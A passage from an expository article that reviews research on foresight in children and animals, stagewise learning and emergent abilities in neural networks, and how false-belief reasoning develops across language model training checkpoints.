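This gives 38% for the first experiment and 40% for the second. The extra five minutes seem to have made little difference, and most four-year-olds may have been guessing in both. The children's explanations are consistent with this. Six of the 24 said that the item would be useful later, and all six had chosen correctly. Six of the other 18 also chose correctly, compared with the three expected from guessing.

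However, a child may fail because she has forgotten the problem. In *Assessing the role of memory in preschoolers' performance on episodic foresight tasks*, 48 children aged three to five did four tasks of this kind and then answered questions about what the problem had been. Older children made better choices and also remembered the problem better. Once the researchers controlled for memory, age no longer made a significant difference to the children's choices.

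This result is consistent with Suddendorf and Corballis's view that people imagine the future by recombining memories of particular events. But it weakens the case that an ability specific to thinking about the future changes at age four. The study included only 48 children, so the researchers could also have missed a modest effect of age.

### Packing for a trip

In *My future self*, Atance and Meltzoff (2005) used a planning task that did not require children to remember. They showed 54 children aged three to five photographs of places such as a desert or a waterfall, asked them to pretend they were about to walk there, and offered three items to take. For the waterfall, the choices were a raincoat, money and a blanket, and the raincoat was the useful one. Even the three-year-olds did well.

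The children may have just chosen whatever went with the picture, so the researchers tested another 54 children with choices that included a wrong item matching the scene. For a walk across a rocky stream, the choices were plasters, a pillow and a fish. Nine of 18 three-year-olds and ten of 18 four-year-olds chose the fish, compared with three of 18 five-year-olds.

| Task | Guessing | Age 3 | Age 4 | Age 5 |
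|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip, with unrelated wrong items | 33% | 74% | 91% | 97% |
| Trip, with a wrong item that matches the scene | 33% | 61% | 75% | 92% |
| Two rooms, three items | 33% | Not reliably above chance | 58% | Not tested |
| Two rooms and a sand-timer, six items | 17% | Not tested | 50% | Not tested |

Atance and Meltzoff conclude that young children can anticipate future states such as thirst or cold, but that the ability is fragile and easily disrupted. The scores may have a simpler explanation, though, since a child who knows that raincoats keep people dry can choose one without picturing herself at the waterfall. Whichever explanation is right, the age at which children seem to acquire foresight depends heavily on which wrong answers a task offers, with three-year-olds passing one task and many four-year-olds failing another.

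### A tube with two exits

Preparing for the future sometimes means preparing for two possible outcomes. In a test that Redshaw and Suddendorf published in 2016, an experimenter drops a ball into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, and the child tries to catch it at the bottom. The ball could come out on either side, so the only sure way to catch it is to put a hand under each exit.

Leahy, Huemer and colleagues (2022) report in *Minimal representations of possibility at age 3* that children of two and a half almost always cover only one exit, so they miss about half the time. Children don't spontaneously and consistently cover both until about four. The test takes a few seconds and everything is in view, so forgetting the problem can't explain why younger children fail.

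Clumsiness probably can't explain why young children often cover only one exit either. Suddendorf, Watson and colleagues (2020) found that three-year-olds tended to cover both exits when something was certain to come out of each, but only one when they couldn't know which exit a single target would take. Leahy and colleagues think that three-year-olds imagine one outcome and treat it as a fact. In one of Leahy and colleagues' own tasks, a coin went into a lone chest and another went into one of a pair. One child said, with no way of knowing, that the second coin was in a particular chest of the pair, so he would throw away the other chest.

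An older child might also pass for a simpler reason, putting one hand at each exit because there are two hands and two exits, without thinking about where the ball could come out. Redshaw and Suddendorf accept that this may explain some of the passes.

According to *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* (2025), four-year-olds cover both exits on the first trial and keep doing so. Two-year-olds rarely cover both on the first trial. Some start to after several attempts, but some of these later go back to covering one. Researchers have taken this to mean that the younger children learn by trial and error, while the older ones understand the problem at once.

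### Do the same children pass every test?

Children pass the two-room test and the forked tube at about the same age. To tell whether a general capacity for foresight appears at four, we also need to know whether the same children pass both. Suppose that a single change has enabled 40% of four-year-olds to pass every foresight task, while the rest guess with a one-in-six chance of success. Scores on any two such tasks would then have a correlation of about 0.67, or about 0.5 if the children who had changed also failed 10% of the time through carelessness. Abilities that develop independently would give a correlation near zero among children of the same age.

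The comparison has to be among children of the same age, because any two skills that improve with age will be correlated in a mixed group. If two tests each correlate 0.5 with age and have nothing else in common, they will correlate 0.25 with each other. The usual correction is

(*r*₁₂ − *r*₁ₐ*r*₂ₐ) / √((1 − *r*₁ₐ²)(1 − *r*₂ₐ²))

where *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the tests and *r*₁ₐ and *r*₂ₐ are their correlations with age. In this example it gives zero.

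Researchers have little direct evidence about these correlations. In a 2024 comment, *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?*, Redshaw and Suddendorf say it is not yet known whether children's results on the forked tube correlate with their results on other tests of alternative possibilities. Studies of related abilities have mixed results. In *A novel test of flexible planning in relation to executive function* (2020), Hanson and colleagues gave five foresight tasks and seven tests of executive function (which includes inhibition and working memory) to children aged three to five. The foresight and executive function scores were unrelated once the researchers controlled for age and language. In *Self-projection in middle childhood* (2021), older children's theory-of-mind scores predicted one of two measures of foresight, even after controls for age, IQ, working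 memory and attention.

These results don't support the idea that all these abilities emerge together in one stage, but they don't refute it either. As with the infant false-belief tests, noisy measurements may hide a real link between the abilities, especially when a test has only one trial.

None of these experiments followed individual children from month to month, so they can't show whether planning develops abruptly or gradually. Following individual children is harder here than for false belief, because a fair test of planning can use each problem only once per child. A researcher who wants 20 results from one child needs 20 new problems of about equal difficulty. Even then, the child may learn that whatever she sees in the first room will matter later. The forked tube is easier to repeat, but two-year-olds can learn from repetition to cover both exits, so an abrupt improvement over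 several visits might be due only to practice.

### Apes that save tools

In a 2006 study, Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call trained bonobos and orangutans to use a tool to get grapes from an apparatus, then blocked access to the apparatus. Each ape could take objects into a waiting room from a set of two suitable tools and six unsuitable ones, and could return to the apparatus an hour later. Suddendorf and Corballis report that the apes came back with a suitable tool in seven of 16 trials on average. An ape that took one object at random and always brought it back would succeed in four on average. One orangutan succeeded in 15. That orangutan and the best bonobo also did better than chance when they had to wait overnight.

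The same tools worked in every trial, so the apes could have learned to value them, as in the model above. Mulcahy and Call ran a control experiment to rule this out. Apes got a grape for bringing back the right tool but never had a chance to use it. They did worse than the apes in the original experiment, which suggested that the original apes had been planning. But Suddendorf and Corballis point out that the control used four other apes. Two of them never brought the tool back, so they never got the reward that might have taught them to. The other two did as well as two of the apes in the original experiment. The control therefore does not rule out association.

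Even a better control would not show that the apes planned for a future desire, because they presumably wanted grapes both when they chose the tool and when they used it. They may have planned how to satisfy a desire they already had, which is more than habit but less than what Tulving's girl does when she takes a spoon to bed after the party.

### Birds that store food

Western scrub-jays, which bury food and retrieve it later, may be the strongest challenge to the present-desire hypothesis. *“These pretzels are making me thirsty” so I’ll have water tomorrow* (2021) cites research on these jays as evidence that some animals anticipate future needs. Tecwyn and colleagues (2013) include studies by Raby and colleagues (2007) and Osvath and Osvath (2008) in a list of experiments whose authors present them as evidence of planning in animals.

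Jays are flexible in how they store and retrieve food. Suddendorf and Corballis describe jays that moved their food if another bird had watched them hide it, but only if they had stolen food themselves. The jays also retrieved worms before nuts when the worms were fresh, but nuts first when the worms had been buried long enough to rot.

Suddendorf and Corballis doubt that this requires imagining the future. Young jays store all kinds of objects well before they begin retrieving them, which suggests that storing is instinctive, and a jay could judge a worm's age by how faint its memory of burying it has become. They want to see the same animal prepare for different needs, such as hunger, thirst and cold, in situations where its species has no instinct to help. This standard is demanding, but instinctive behavior doesn't count as planning in children either.

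### A falling stone

Apes have mostly failed the forked-tube test. Redshaw, Suddendorf and colleagues tested five chimpanzees, five orangutans and four monkeys. Five of the 14 animals covered both exits at some point without having seen anyone do it, so they were physically able to. But all five later went back to covering one exit, which suggests that they hadn't realised why covering both was better.

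Lambert and Osvath (2018), in *Comparing chimpanzees' preparatory responses to known and unknown future outcomes*, questioned whether the test is reliable for chimpanzees. When two rewards fell at once through two parallel tubes, chimpanzees covered both exits in only 24% of trials, which suggests that covering two exits at once is unnatural for them. When a single reward could fall through either tube, they covered both exits in 3% of trials. Redshaw and Suddendorf take the difference as a sign that uncertainty itself is a problem for chimpanzees. But the incentives also differed. Covering the second exit gained the chimpanzee a whole extra reward in the first case and half a reward on average in the second.

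In *Chimpanzees prepare for alternative possible outcomes*, Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2023) had chimpanzees guard food instead of catching it. Fifteen chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda each had two pieces of food in front of them, on separate platforms that could tilt. A person tried to steal food by dropping a stone down a tube onto a platform. The stone would tip the food out of the chimpanzee's reach unless the chimpanzee held the platform steady. With a straight tube, the stone could land on only one platform, while with a forked tube it could land on either. The chimpanzees held both platforms in 73% of trials with the forked tube and 49% with the straight one.

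Redshaw and Suddendorf argue that holding both platforms is no sign of careful reasoning, because the chimpanzees did it half the time with the straight tube, where it was pointless. They add that the extra 24 points could come from attention. With an exit pointing at each piece of food, a chimpanzee may have noticed both pieces and wanted to hold on to them, without considering that the stone could fall on either side.

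Engelmann and colleagues considered a similar objection, that the chimpanzees learned to respond to the number of exits. They replied that performance didn't improve over the trials, and that the same doubt would apply to every earlier forked-tube study, including those with children. The lack of improvement is evidence against learning, but not against attention. The doubt does apply to the children's studies, though those had only one reward to attend to. A forked tube with one branch visibly blocked would help test the attention explanation, because it would have two exits but only one possible outcome. If the chimpanzees still held both platforms more often than with a straight tube, attention would be the better explanation.

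Elephants don't seem to do better than most apes. In the 2025 study, Asian elephants tested alone on a forked tube performed much like two-year-old children and some of the primates.

### Is foresight uniquely human?

The strong view is that only humans can travel mentally to a future event and prepare for it. In an interview with Bhattacharya (2023), *‘The human mind is a virtual time machine’*, Suddendorf presents foresight as central to what makes humans unique. In support of the strong view, many four-year-olds have met all four requirements for a fair test, but no animal clearly has.

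On the graded view, foresight has several parts, and other species have some of them. Mulcahy and Call's apes kept a tool overnight for later use, jays adjust what they store and where, and chimpanzees may prepare for more than one outcome. Each result has a simpler explanation, but a different one in each case.

The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Suddendorf and Corballis accepted in 2007 that great apes might have limited foresight that serves only their current needs, and that nobody could yet firmly conclude that animals lack the full ability. Redshaw and Suddendorf now suggest that animals may represent two possible futures without understanding that only one can happen. They cite brain recordings suggesting that rodents represent alternative futures. If either suggestion is right, foresight has a lasting intermediate form, as theory of mind may have.

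Human foresight is also less consistent than the strong view implies. Redshaw and Suddendorf note that both adults and children often fail to allow for the difference between what they want now and what they will want later. An adult who shops while hungry and buys too much has the ability that Bischof and Bischof-Köhler denied to animals, but isn't using it. An ape that leaves the water behind when it isn't thirsty might be making the same mistake.

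## Do neural networks change in jumps while they are trained?

By the 1990s, psychologists were looking for catastrophe flags in neural networks as well as in children, to find out whether networks were good models of child development. In 1989, James McClelland published a network that learned the balance-scale task through many small changes to its weights. Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, repeated his simulations and applied tests from catastrophe theory. They found no evidence of a transition between stages. Since similar tests on children had found such evidence, they concluded that networks of this kind lacked something that children have.

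They also gave networks a task in which the correct response changes after the learner has mastered it. How a learner adapts to the change suggests whether it learned a rule or only separate links between stimuli and responses. The networks behaved as if they had learned only separate links.

Schapiro and McClelland's later balance-scale network did show jumps and hysteresis, but only within a single test, and none of their simulations showed divergence. They also point out that a network can imitate rule-following as closely as you like, so no single pattern of answers proves that a child uses rules. But some patterns are more likely under one theory than the other. If change is continuous, a child in transition should be partly sensitive to distance, and some studies find that children reason better when one side of the scale has a much stronger turning force. Supporters of the rule theory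 reply that this happens only when the difference is extreme.

### A network that passes a false-belief task

Raijmakers and Molenaar (2004) discuss another kind of network, which models growth by adding units as it learns. *A constructivist connectionist model of transitions on false-belief tasks* (Berthiaume, Shultz and Onishi, 2013) uses this kind to simulate the change-of-location task. The inputs encoded where an object started, where it ended up and whether a person was watching. The network predicted how likely the person was to search in each of four places. Whenever learning stalled, the program added a hidden unit between the inputs and the outputs.

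In the training examples, people had true beliefs twice as often as false ones. Before the program added any hidden units, the 56 networks on average made the same mistake as three-year-olds, predicting that a person with a false belief would search where the object really was. With one hidden unit, their average prediction switched to where the person believed the object was.

A two-box version shows why the extra unit matters. Let *x* be 1 if the object ends up in the yellow box and 0 if it ends up in the green one. Let *y* be 1 if the person missed the move and 0 if she saw it. She should search the yellow box when exactly one of *x* and *y* is 1. A network without hidden units can only calculate a weighted sum, *ux* + *vy* + *c*, and predict "yellow" when the sum is positive. Predicting yellow correctly requires *u* + *c* and *v* + *c* to be positive, so their sum, *u* + *v* + 2*c*, must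 be positive. Predicting green correctly requires *c* and *u* + *v* + *c* to be zero or negative, so their sum, which is also *u* + *v* + 2*c*, must be zero or negative. No weights satisfy both conditions, so no amount of training can make the network correct in all four cases.

Individual networks improved gradually, even though adding a unit abruptly changes what a network can learn. No single network passed every test pattern with one hidden unit. Each got more of them right as training continued, and on average the networks had about seven hidden units by the end. The apparent switch came from the definition of success, which required only that the average error be lower for the correct place than for the wrong one, a threshold that a gradually changing average has to cross at some point.

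The stages also depended on the training examples. When false beliefs were as common as true ones, the networks never went through a stage of making the three-year-old's mistake. In a second experiment, the networks also had to predict where someone would go to avoid an object, which children learn to do later. The networks learned this later too, but when there were only two places instead of four, they learned both tasks at the same time.

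Berthiaume and colleagues also trained fixed-size networks with backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting weights, including in language models. These networks learned neither the childlike answer nor the correct one, so they aren't evidence that learning is gradual.

### Hundreds of networks that differ only in their seed

Developers usually train one large language model of each size, so a chart of scores against size has one point per size. If the score jumps from one size to the next, the larger model may have crossed a threshold, or it may just have had a luckier random seed.

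To distinguish these, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2026) trained 200 small transformers at each size, each from a different random seed. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, writing the answer backwards with hints that marked each digit's position. The test used 40-digit numbers, so a network could pass only if what it had learned also worked on numbers longer than those in training.

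At many sizes the results formed two clusters, one high and one low. This is better evidence of two states than two-peaked scores in children, because children in a group differ in age and experience, while networks of the same size had the same amount of training and differed only in the chance elements. However, Zhao and colleagues tested the networks after training had finished, so the successful ones may have learned suddenly or gradually.

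Suppose that a share *q* of the networks succeed, with an average score of *s*, and the rest average *f*. The overall average is then

*qs* + (1 − *q*)*f*

If *s* is 90% and *f* is 5%, raising *q* from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the average from 39% to 56%. But the most common result jumps from about 5% to about 90%, because successes now outnumber failures. A developer who trained one network at each of these two sizes would see a leap from failure to success 36% of the time. In 16% of cases, the larger network would fail where the smaller one had succeeded.

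The real results were similar. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped, but the share of networks that scored above 20% rose more smoothly, and so did the average score of those networks. A sudden improvement in a single series of models can therefore come from a gradual change in the chance of success.

This also affects how much warning developers get. If 5% of networks of a given size would acquire an ability, a single training run will fail to produce it 95% of the time, but 80 runs have a 98% chance of producing it at least once. Developers can afford 80 runs of a small network but not of a large one.

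### Where the distribution itself changes abruptly

The smallest networks all failed the addition test. Highly successful ones first appeared when the researchers went from two layers to three, or from one attention head per layer to two. (An attention head is a component that collects information from earlier in the text.) The successful networks formed a separate high cluster as soon as they appeared, rather than the low cluster gradually spreading upwards and splitting. Zhao and colleagues interpret this size as the minimum capacity for learning the skill, and it is well below the size at which most networks succeeded.

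"Abruptly" here means between one tested size and the next. These steps are large, since a third layer makes a network 50% deeper and a second head doubles its width. A counting task gives better evidence of a real limit. Networks with one layer were almost perfect on the lengths they had trained on but always failed to count beyond them, however wide they were.

On the counting task, the networks' average score fell and then rose as the networks got wider. Among those that scored at least 50%, the average kept rising, so the overall average fell because fewer networks reached that score.

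The researchers then tested a real language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion weights. They made 80 copies, replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, and trained each copy on a mixture of news articles and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They did this because training the model from scratch 80 times would have taken too much computing power.

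| Share of exam questions in the training mixture | Scores of the 80 copies |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | All around 25% or above |

Guessing among four options would give 25%, so a copy that scored near 0% wasn't giving answers in the required form. The split at 10% therefore mainly separates copies that had learned the format from those that hadn't. Both groups may have kept much the same knowledge from the original model, just as a child may understand false beliefs before she can deal with the question. A version of Qwen three times as large learned the format reliably from the same mixture.

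In another experiment, small networks learned to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main auxiliary verb, which is correct in English. The test used sentences for which the two rules gave different answers. Most networks with three layers scored around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most networks with six layers scored 100%, and some scored 0%. This looks like divergence in the cusp model, because changing one condition, the size of the network, replaced a middle state with two extreme ones.

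### Jumps that come from the scoring method

Some apparent jumps come from the way researchers score a test, an argument Zhao and colleagues associate with Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo. Suppose a network is tested on addition, and a 40-digit answer counts as right only if every digit is right. If the network gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁴⁰. Raising *p* from 90% to 99% then raises the score from 1.5% to 67%. The network would seem to have suddenly learned to add, although it had become only a little more accurate on each digit. Scoring each digit separately would show the gradual improvement. However, Schaeffer and colleagues found that about 8% of the tests with the sharpest jumps in one large collection still had jumps under more gradual measures.

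Zhao and colleagues checked whether their two clusters had the same cause. They replaced the pass-or-fail score with the loss, which rises as a network gives the correct digit less probability. For each sum they took the loss on the worst digit, then averaged across sums. This measure has no cut-off, so a tiny change in a network's predictions can't make its score jump, but the two clusters remained. The exam scores also still had two peaks when measured by loss (*p* < 0.001), and the loss separated groups among the low-scoring copies that the ordinary score did not.

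Hartelman and Molenaar showed that a change of scale can create or flatten peaks, so two peaks in the loss don't prove two stable states. But the addition clusters also appeared when the researchers used the probability of the least likely digit, and a scoring artefact is unlikely to explain the results on all three measures. The copies' loss on ordinary text had a single smooth peak, so random seeds don't split networks into groups on everything they learn.

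### Stages within one training run

To see how a single network changes, researchers compare its checkpoints. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, divided the training of a very small language model, with about three million weights, into five stages:

| Stage | Training steps | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 900 | Learns which word or piece of a word tends to follow another |
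| 2 | 900 to 6,500 | Learns common longer phrases and starts to use position |
| 3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Some attention heads begin to focus on the preceding word or piece |
| 4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Other heads learn to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text |
| 5 | 17,000 to 50,000 | No significant change found |

By the fourth stage, if a text has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and "Mrs" comes up again, the model can predict "Dalloway" even if the name was rare in its training data.

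The researchers chose the stages without looking at these abilities. They used the local learning coefficient to estimate how much the model's weights could vary without making its predictions worse. The coefficient is low when many small changes make no difference. They placed the boundaries where it briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in behaviour during each stage. They found matching changes, which is some evidence that the stages are not an arbitrary division of the run.

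But a stage isn't the same as a jump, since the fourth one took 8,500 steps, about a sixth of the whole run. The researchers also found the stage boundaries on a logarithmic time scale, where going from 8,500 to 17,000 steps takes up the same space as going from 1 to 2. Late changes therefore look more compressed than they would on an ordinary time scale. During the second stage, attention heads that would later work together began to connect before the model's answers or attention patterns had measurably changed. The model's later ability to continue patterns therefore began gradually, and tests of its behaviour would have missed that beginning.

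The theory behind the method does allow for real jumps. In Bayesian statistics, which weighs every possible setting of the weights by how well it explains *n* examples, the most plausible region of settings is roughly the one with the lowest value of

*nL* + *λ* ln *n*

where *L* is the average loss per example and *λ* is the local learning coefficient. Suppose that one region has a loss 0.01 lower than another, but its *λ* is 10 higher. The second, simpler region is more plausible until *n* reaches about 9,100. By 10,000 examples, the odds favour the more accurate region by more than 2,000 to 1. The switch is between two separate solutions, without any need for a plausible one halfway. But actual training moves a single set of weights in small steps, and Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the connection between the two processes isn't yet understood. They expect change in larger models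 to be more gradual.

Models trained from other seeds went through similar stages. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) compared the same model with three others trained from different seeds. They mapped how strongly each attention head helped or hindered the prediction of different kinds of text. The maps developed in very similar ways in all four.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) looked for phases in a much wider range of models. They used 1,418 checkpoints from models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights, including transformers and two other designs, Mamba and RWKV. At each checkpoint, they measured how well three simple properties of a word explained the probability the model gave it: how common the word is, how often it follows the few words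 before it, and how similar its meaning is to the rest of the text.

All the models went through three phases. In the first, their predictions came to depend heavily on how common a word is. At the peak of this phase, the three clues explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. In the second, the influence of word frequency fell while that of five-word sequences rose. In the third, both levelled off. Larger models usually changed earlier in one family of transformers and later in another.

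Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting text may itself force models through these phases. The evidence is broad for transformers but narrower for the other two designs, which they tested only in models of 130 to 169 million weights. The phases also overlap, with one influence growing as another shrinks, so the change looks more like children passing theory-of-mind tasks in a fixed order than like a jump. But the smooth curves combine predictions for about 78,000 words, and they could hide sudden changes in the predictions for individual words, just as an average over children can hide sudden changes in one child.

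Seeds made very little difference in this study. From the 80th training step on, predictions from the models that the researchers trained themselves correlated at 0.93 or higher across seeds and even across designs. This is compatible with the split among the addition networks, because every model gets better at predicting ordinary text by learning the same common patterns, while the addition test depends on how a network handles lengths that weren't in its training data. Two networks can make similar predictions on nearly all ordinary text and still differ completely on such a test.

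### Which catastrophe flags have researchers found in networks?

Raijmakers and colleagues found no transition at all. The other studies offer some evidence on most of the eight flags that van der Maas and Molenaar recommended for children:

| Flag | Evidence from networks |
|---|---|
| Sudden jump | Present within a test in Schapiro and McClelland, and between network sizes in Zhao and colleagues |
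| Bimodality | Present in both studies |
| Inaccessible region | Suggested by the separate clusters in Zhao and colleagues, but their three-layer grammar networks settled in the middle |
| Hysteresis | Present within a test in Schapiro and McClelland, but not tested during training by Zhao, Hoogland or Michaelov and their colleagues |
| Divergence | Absent in Schapiro and McClelland, though the grammar networks showed something similar |
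| Anomalous variance | Large differences between seeds, which are not the same as unstable answers from one network |
| Divergence of linear response | Not measured in the studies of language models above |
| Critical slowing down | Not measured in the studies of language models above |

Bimodality is the best-supported flag so far, but hysteresis would be more informative. Hysteresis is also easier to test in networks than in children, because researchers can control what a network learns from. For example, they could start training a copy of Qwen on a mixture with 5% exam questions, slowly raise the share to 20%, then lower it again. If the copy learned the answer format at 12% but kept it until the share fell to 6%, that would suggest hysteresis. But slow forgetting could produce the same pattern, so the researchers would have to wait at each level until the score stopped changing.

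Developers could test for critical slowing down by making small random changes to the weights at successive checkpoints and counting the training steps needed to recover. If recovery kept getting slower while the test score was still flat, they would have a warning that a change was coming, although a steep but continuous improvement could produce the same pattern.

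## How have belief reasoning, self-knowledge and long tasks grown in language models?

Researchers have given language models many of the tests that psychologists devised for children. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Michal Kosinski had a research assistant write 40 new false-belief tasks, so that models couldn't have memorised them from their training text. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman then made small changes to such tasks. In the original version of one, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original tasks but failed the altered ones.

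Those models are several years old, and both researchers tested only finished models. To see how belief reasoning grows, researchers have to test checkpoints from the same training run, much as Flynn and Baker tested the same children month after month.

### The wine in the garage

Three studies from 2026 use the same 192 short stories, which Sean Trott and his colleagues wrote for an earlier experiment. In one story, David puts some wine in the garage. Marta later moves it to the fridge, either while David is out or while he watches. The story breaks off after either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". Each of the 12 plots has 16 versions, which differ in what the character saw, how the last sentence begins and the order in which the story mentions the two places.

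The researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two places as the next word:

log-odds = log₂(*p*(garage) / *p*(fridge))

If the log-odds are positive, the model favours the garage. This is right if David missed the move and wrong if he watched it.

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 models with public weights in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. In 14 of them, the log-odds reliably depended on what the story's character had seen. The best models got 74.5% of the stories right and the average model got 56.4%, compared with about 83% for people. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the number of weights.

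The apparent slope comes from one line drawn through five families of models, and that line would still rise smoothly if each family had a jump at a different size. Size also left much of the variation unexplained. Versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion weights scored highest, above versions with 32 billion.

### From one checkpoint to the next

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, gave the stories to checkpoints from two model families. The four Pythia models have 14 million to 12 billion weights and were trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The three OLMo 2 models have 1, 7 and 13 billion weights and were trained on 4 to 5 trillion tokens.

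Pythia models of every size stayed at chance throughout training. So did the smallest OLMo 2 model, even though it had trained on a lot of text. Only the two larger OLMo 2 models improved, relatively late in pretraining. A model therefore seems to need both enough parameters and enough training text to do better than chance.

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, found that the OLMo 2 model with 7 billion weights needed at least 300 billion tokens to stay above chance on the false-belief stories. That is early on a linear scale, less than a tenth of the way through pretraining, but it would be near the end of a chart where each step means ten times as much text.

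The same model learned grammar much earlier. It passed 80% on a broad grammar test within 25 billion training tokens and stayed there, whereas its false-belief scores kept fluctuating. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested every available checkpoint and found that scores varied considerably from one to the next, as in the monthly studies of children.

Rivière and colleagues also checked whether the model could follow the plain facts of a story before it could follow beliefs. They created 768 new items by replacing the last sentence with one of four others, such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the". In the 13-billion-weight model, knowledge of where the object was at the start and at the end generally improved before belief reasoning and reached a higher level. The model also learned early who had moved the object.

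This order makes sense, because nobody can work out that David is wrong about the wine without knowing where it is. But the model was oddly unreliable on some facts, such as who had first placed the object. It tended to name the character who moved it later. Another test ended the story with "Marta thinks the wine is in the". Marta moved the wine herself, so she knows where it is, but the model still favoured the garage. It was more likely to make this mistake in stories where David had a false belief, as if it had mixed up the two characters.

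A psychologist would be puzzled if a child knew where Sally would look but not who had put the marble in the basket. Rivière and colleagues suggest that the model may be sensitive to the story in several overlapping ways instead of having one ability to reason about minds.

### Getting the easy story wrong

Children tend to start failing the true-belief version of the task at about four, just as they begin to pass the false-belief version. The 13-billion-weight model showed a similar pattern near the end of pretraining. Its accuracy suddenly dropped below chance on true-belief stories ending with "thinks", as it rose above chance on false-belief stories ending with "goes to get".

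Kouwenhoven and colleagues report how four sizes of OLMo 2 performed at the end of pretraining:

| Weights | "Goes to get", false belief | "Goes to get", true belief | "Thinks", false belief | "Thinks", true belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 77% | 29% | 75% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 100% | 56% | 69% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 90% | 94% | 19% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 75% | 98% | 35% |

These scores are easy to misread. With "goes to get", the 7-billion-weight model nearly always named the place where the object really was, so it got almost every true-belief story right without considering what anyone believed. With "thinks", the 13-billion-weight model usually named the first place, whatever the character had seen. A better measure is how much more often a model names the first place when the character missed the move than when he watched it:

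false-belief accuracy + true-belief accuracy − 100%

This is zero for a model that ignores what the character saw. With "goes to get", it rises from 2 to 4, 44 and 58 points as the models get larger, so belief reasoning seems to leap between 7 and 13 billion weights. With "thinks", it climbs unevenly, from 4 to 25, 13 and 33 points. There was also only one training run of each size, and networks trained from different seeds can differ greatly on tests like this.

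The word "thinks" probably misleads the models because of how people use it. If you know that Bo went to the store, you would normally say that Alex "knows" it too, so saying that Alex "thinks" it suggests Alex may be wrong. A model trained on such sentences could learn to associate "thinks" with mistaken beliefs.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested this by changing the model's internal state. They took pairs of stories that differed only in the last sentence, recorded the numbers inside the model for each, and averaged the differences to get a direction that stood for "thinks". When they added this direction to stories that ended with "goes to get", the model did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. Subtracting it from true-belief stories with "thinks" improved the answers. This is stronger evidence than psychologists have for their explanations of the children's dip, because they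 can't remove one word's influence from a child's thinking.

The two dips may still have different causes. The leading explanation for the children's dip is that five-year-olds suspect a trick in such an obvious question, but OLMo 2 was only continuing a text at this stage, not answering a question. Children also recover by about the age of ten, whereas post-training didn't remove the effect of "thinks" in OLMo 2 and made the largest model worse on true beliefs. But part of the cause may be the same, because children also learn what "thinks" implies from how people use it. Trott and colleagues found that adults, too, lean towards attributing a false belief after "thinks", about as strongly as many of the models do.

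The sudden change near the end of pretraining is weak evidence of a jump in belief reasoning. Accuracy fell on true-belief questions and rose on false-belief ones because the model named the object's first location more often. A general shift towards that location would produce both changes, even if the model made no more use of what the character saw.

Scoring each story as right or wrong may also have exaggerated a small shift in the log-odds, but this can't be the full explanation because the log-odds also shifted suddenly near the end. However, Rivière and colleagues spaced their checkpoints further apart as training went on. If each checkpoint had seen 1.5 times as much text as the one before, the last gap alone would cover a third of the run. A change within that gap would look sudden on the chart even if it took over a trillion tokens.

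### A network that learned only false beliefs

By the time a large model passes false-belief tests, it has also learned a lot about the world. In *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks*, Wang and Wang (2025) avoided this by training small transformers only on Sally-Anne stories. All the training questions were first-order, about where a character thinks an object is. The test also included second-order questions, about what one character thinks another thinks, and third-order questions, which add one more character.

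The networks got nearly all the first-order questions right. With three places to choose from, they got 56% to 79% of the second-order questions right, depending on the number of characters and how they interacted, and 46% to 69% of the third-order ones. Guessing would get 33% right.

Accuracy fell by 15 to 42 percentage points from first-order to second-order questions, but only by 2 to 12 points from second-order to third-order. Wang and Wang conclude that thinking about beliefs about beliefs is a qualitative leap, as some psychologists believe it is for children. A simpler explanation is that training included only first-order questions, so second-order questions were the first unfamiliar kind. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could train a network on second-order questions and test whether it still answered first-order ones more accurately.

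Networks with 80 million weights did about as well as those with 370 million, and scores then rose gradually to over 80% at about a billion. This is evidence against a sudden jump in ability at a particular size, at least for this task and above 80 million weights. But the networks were tested only after training, so the ability might still have appeared abruptly during training.

### GPT-5 and its contemporaries

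The open models in these studies are much weaker than the best commercial ones. An experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested OpenAI's models for the curse of knowledge, the tendency to think that others will act on what you know. The models had to estimate how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100% to the container where she wrongly believed the object was, and 0% to the one that held it.

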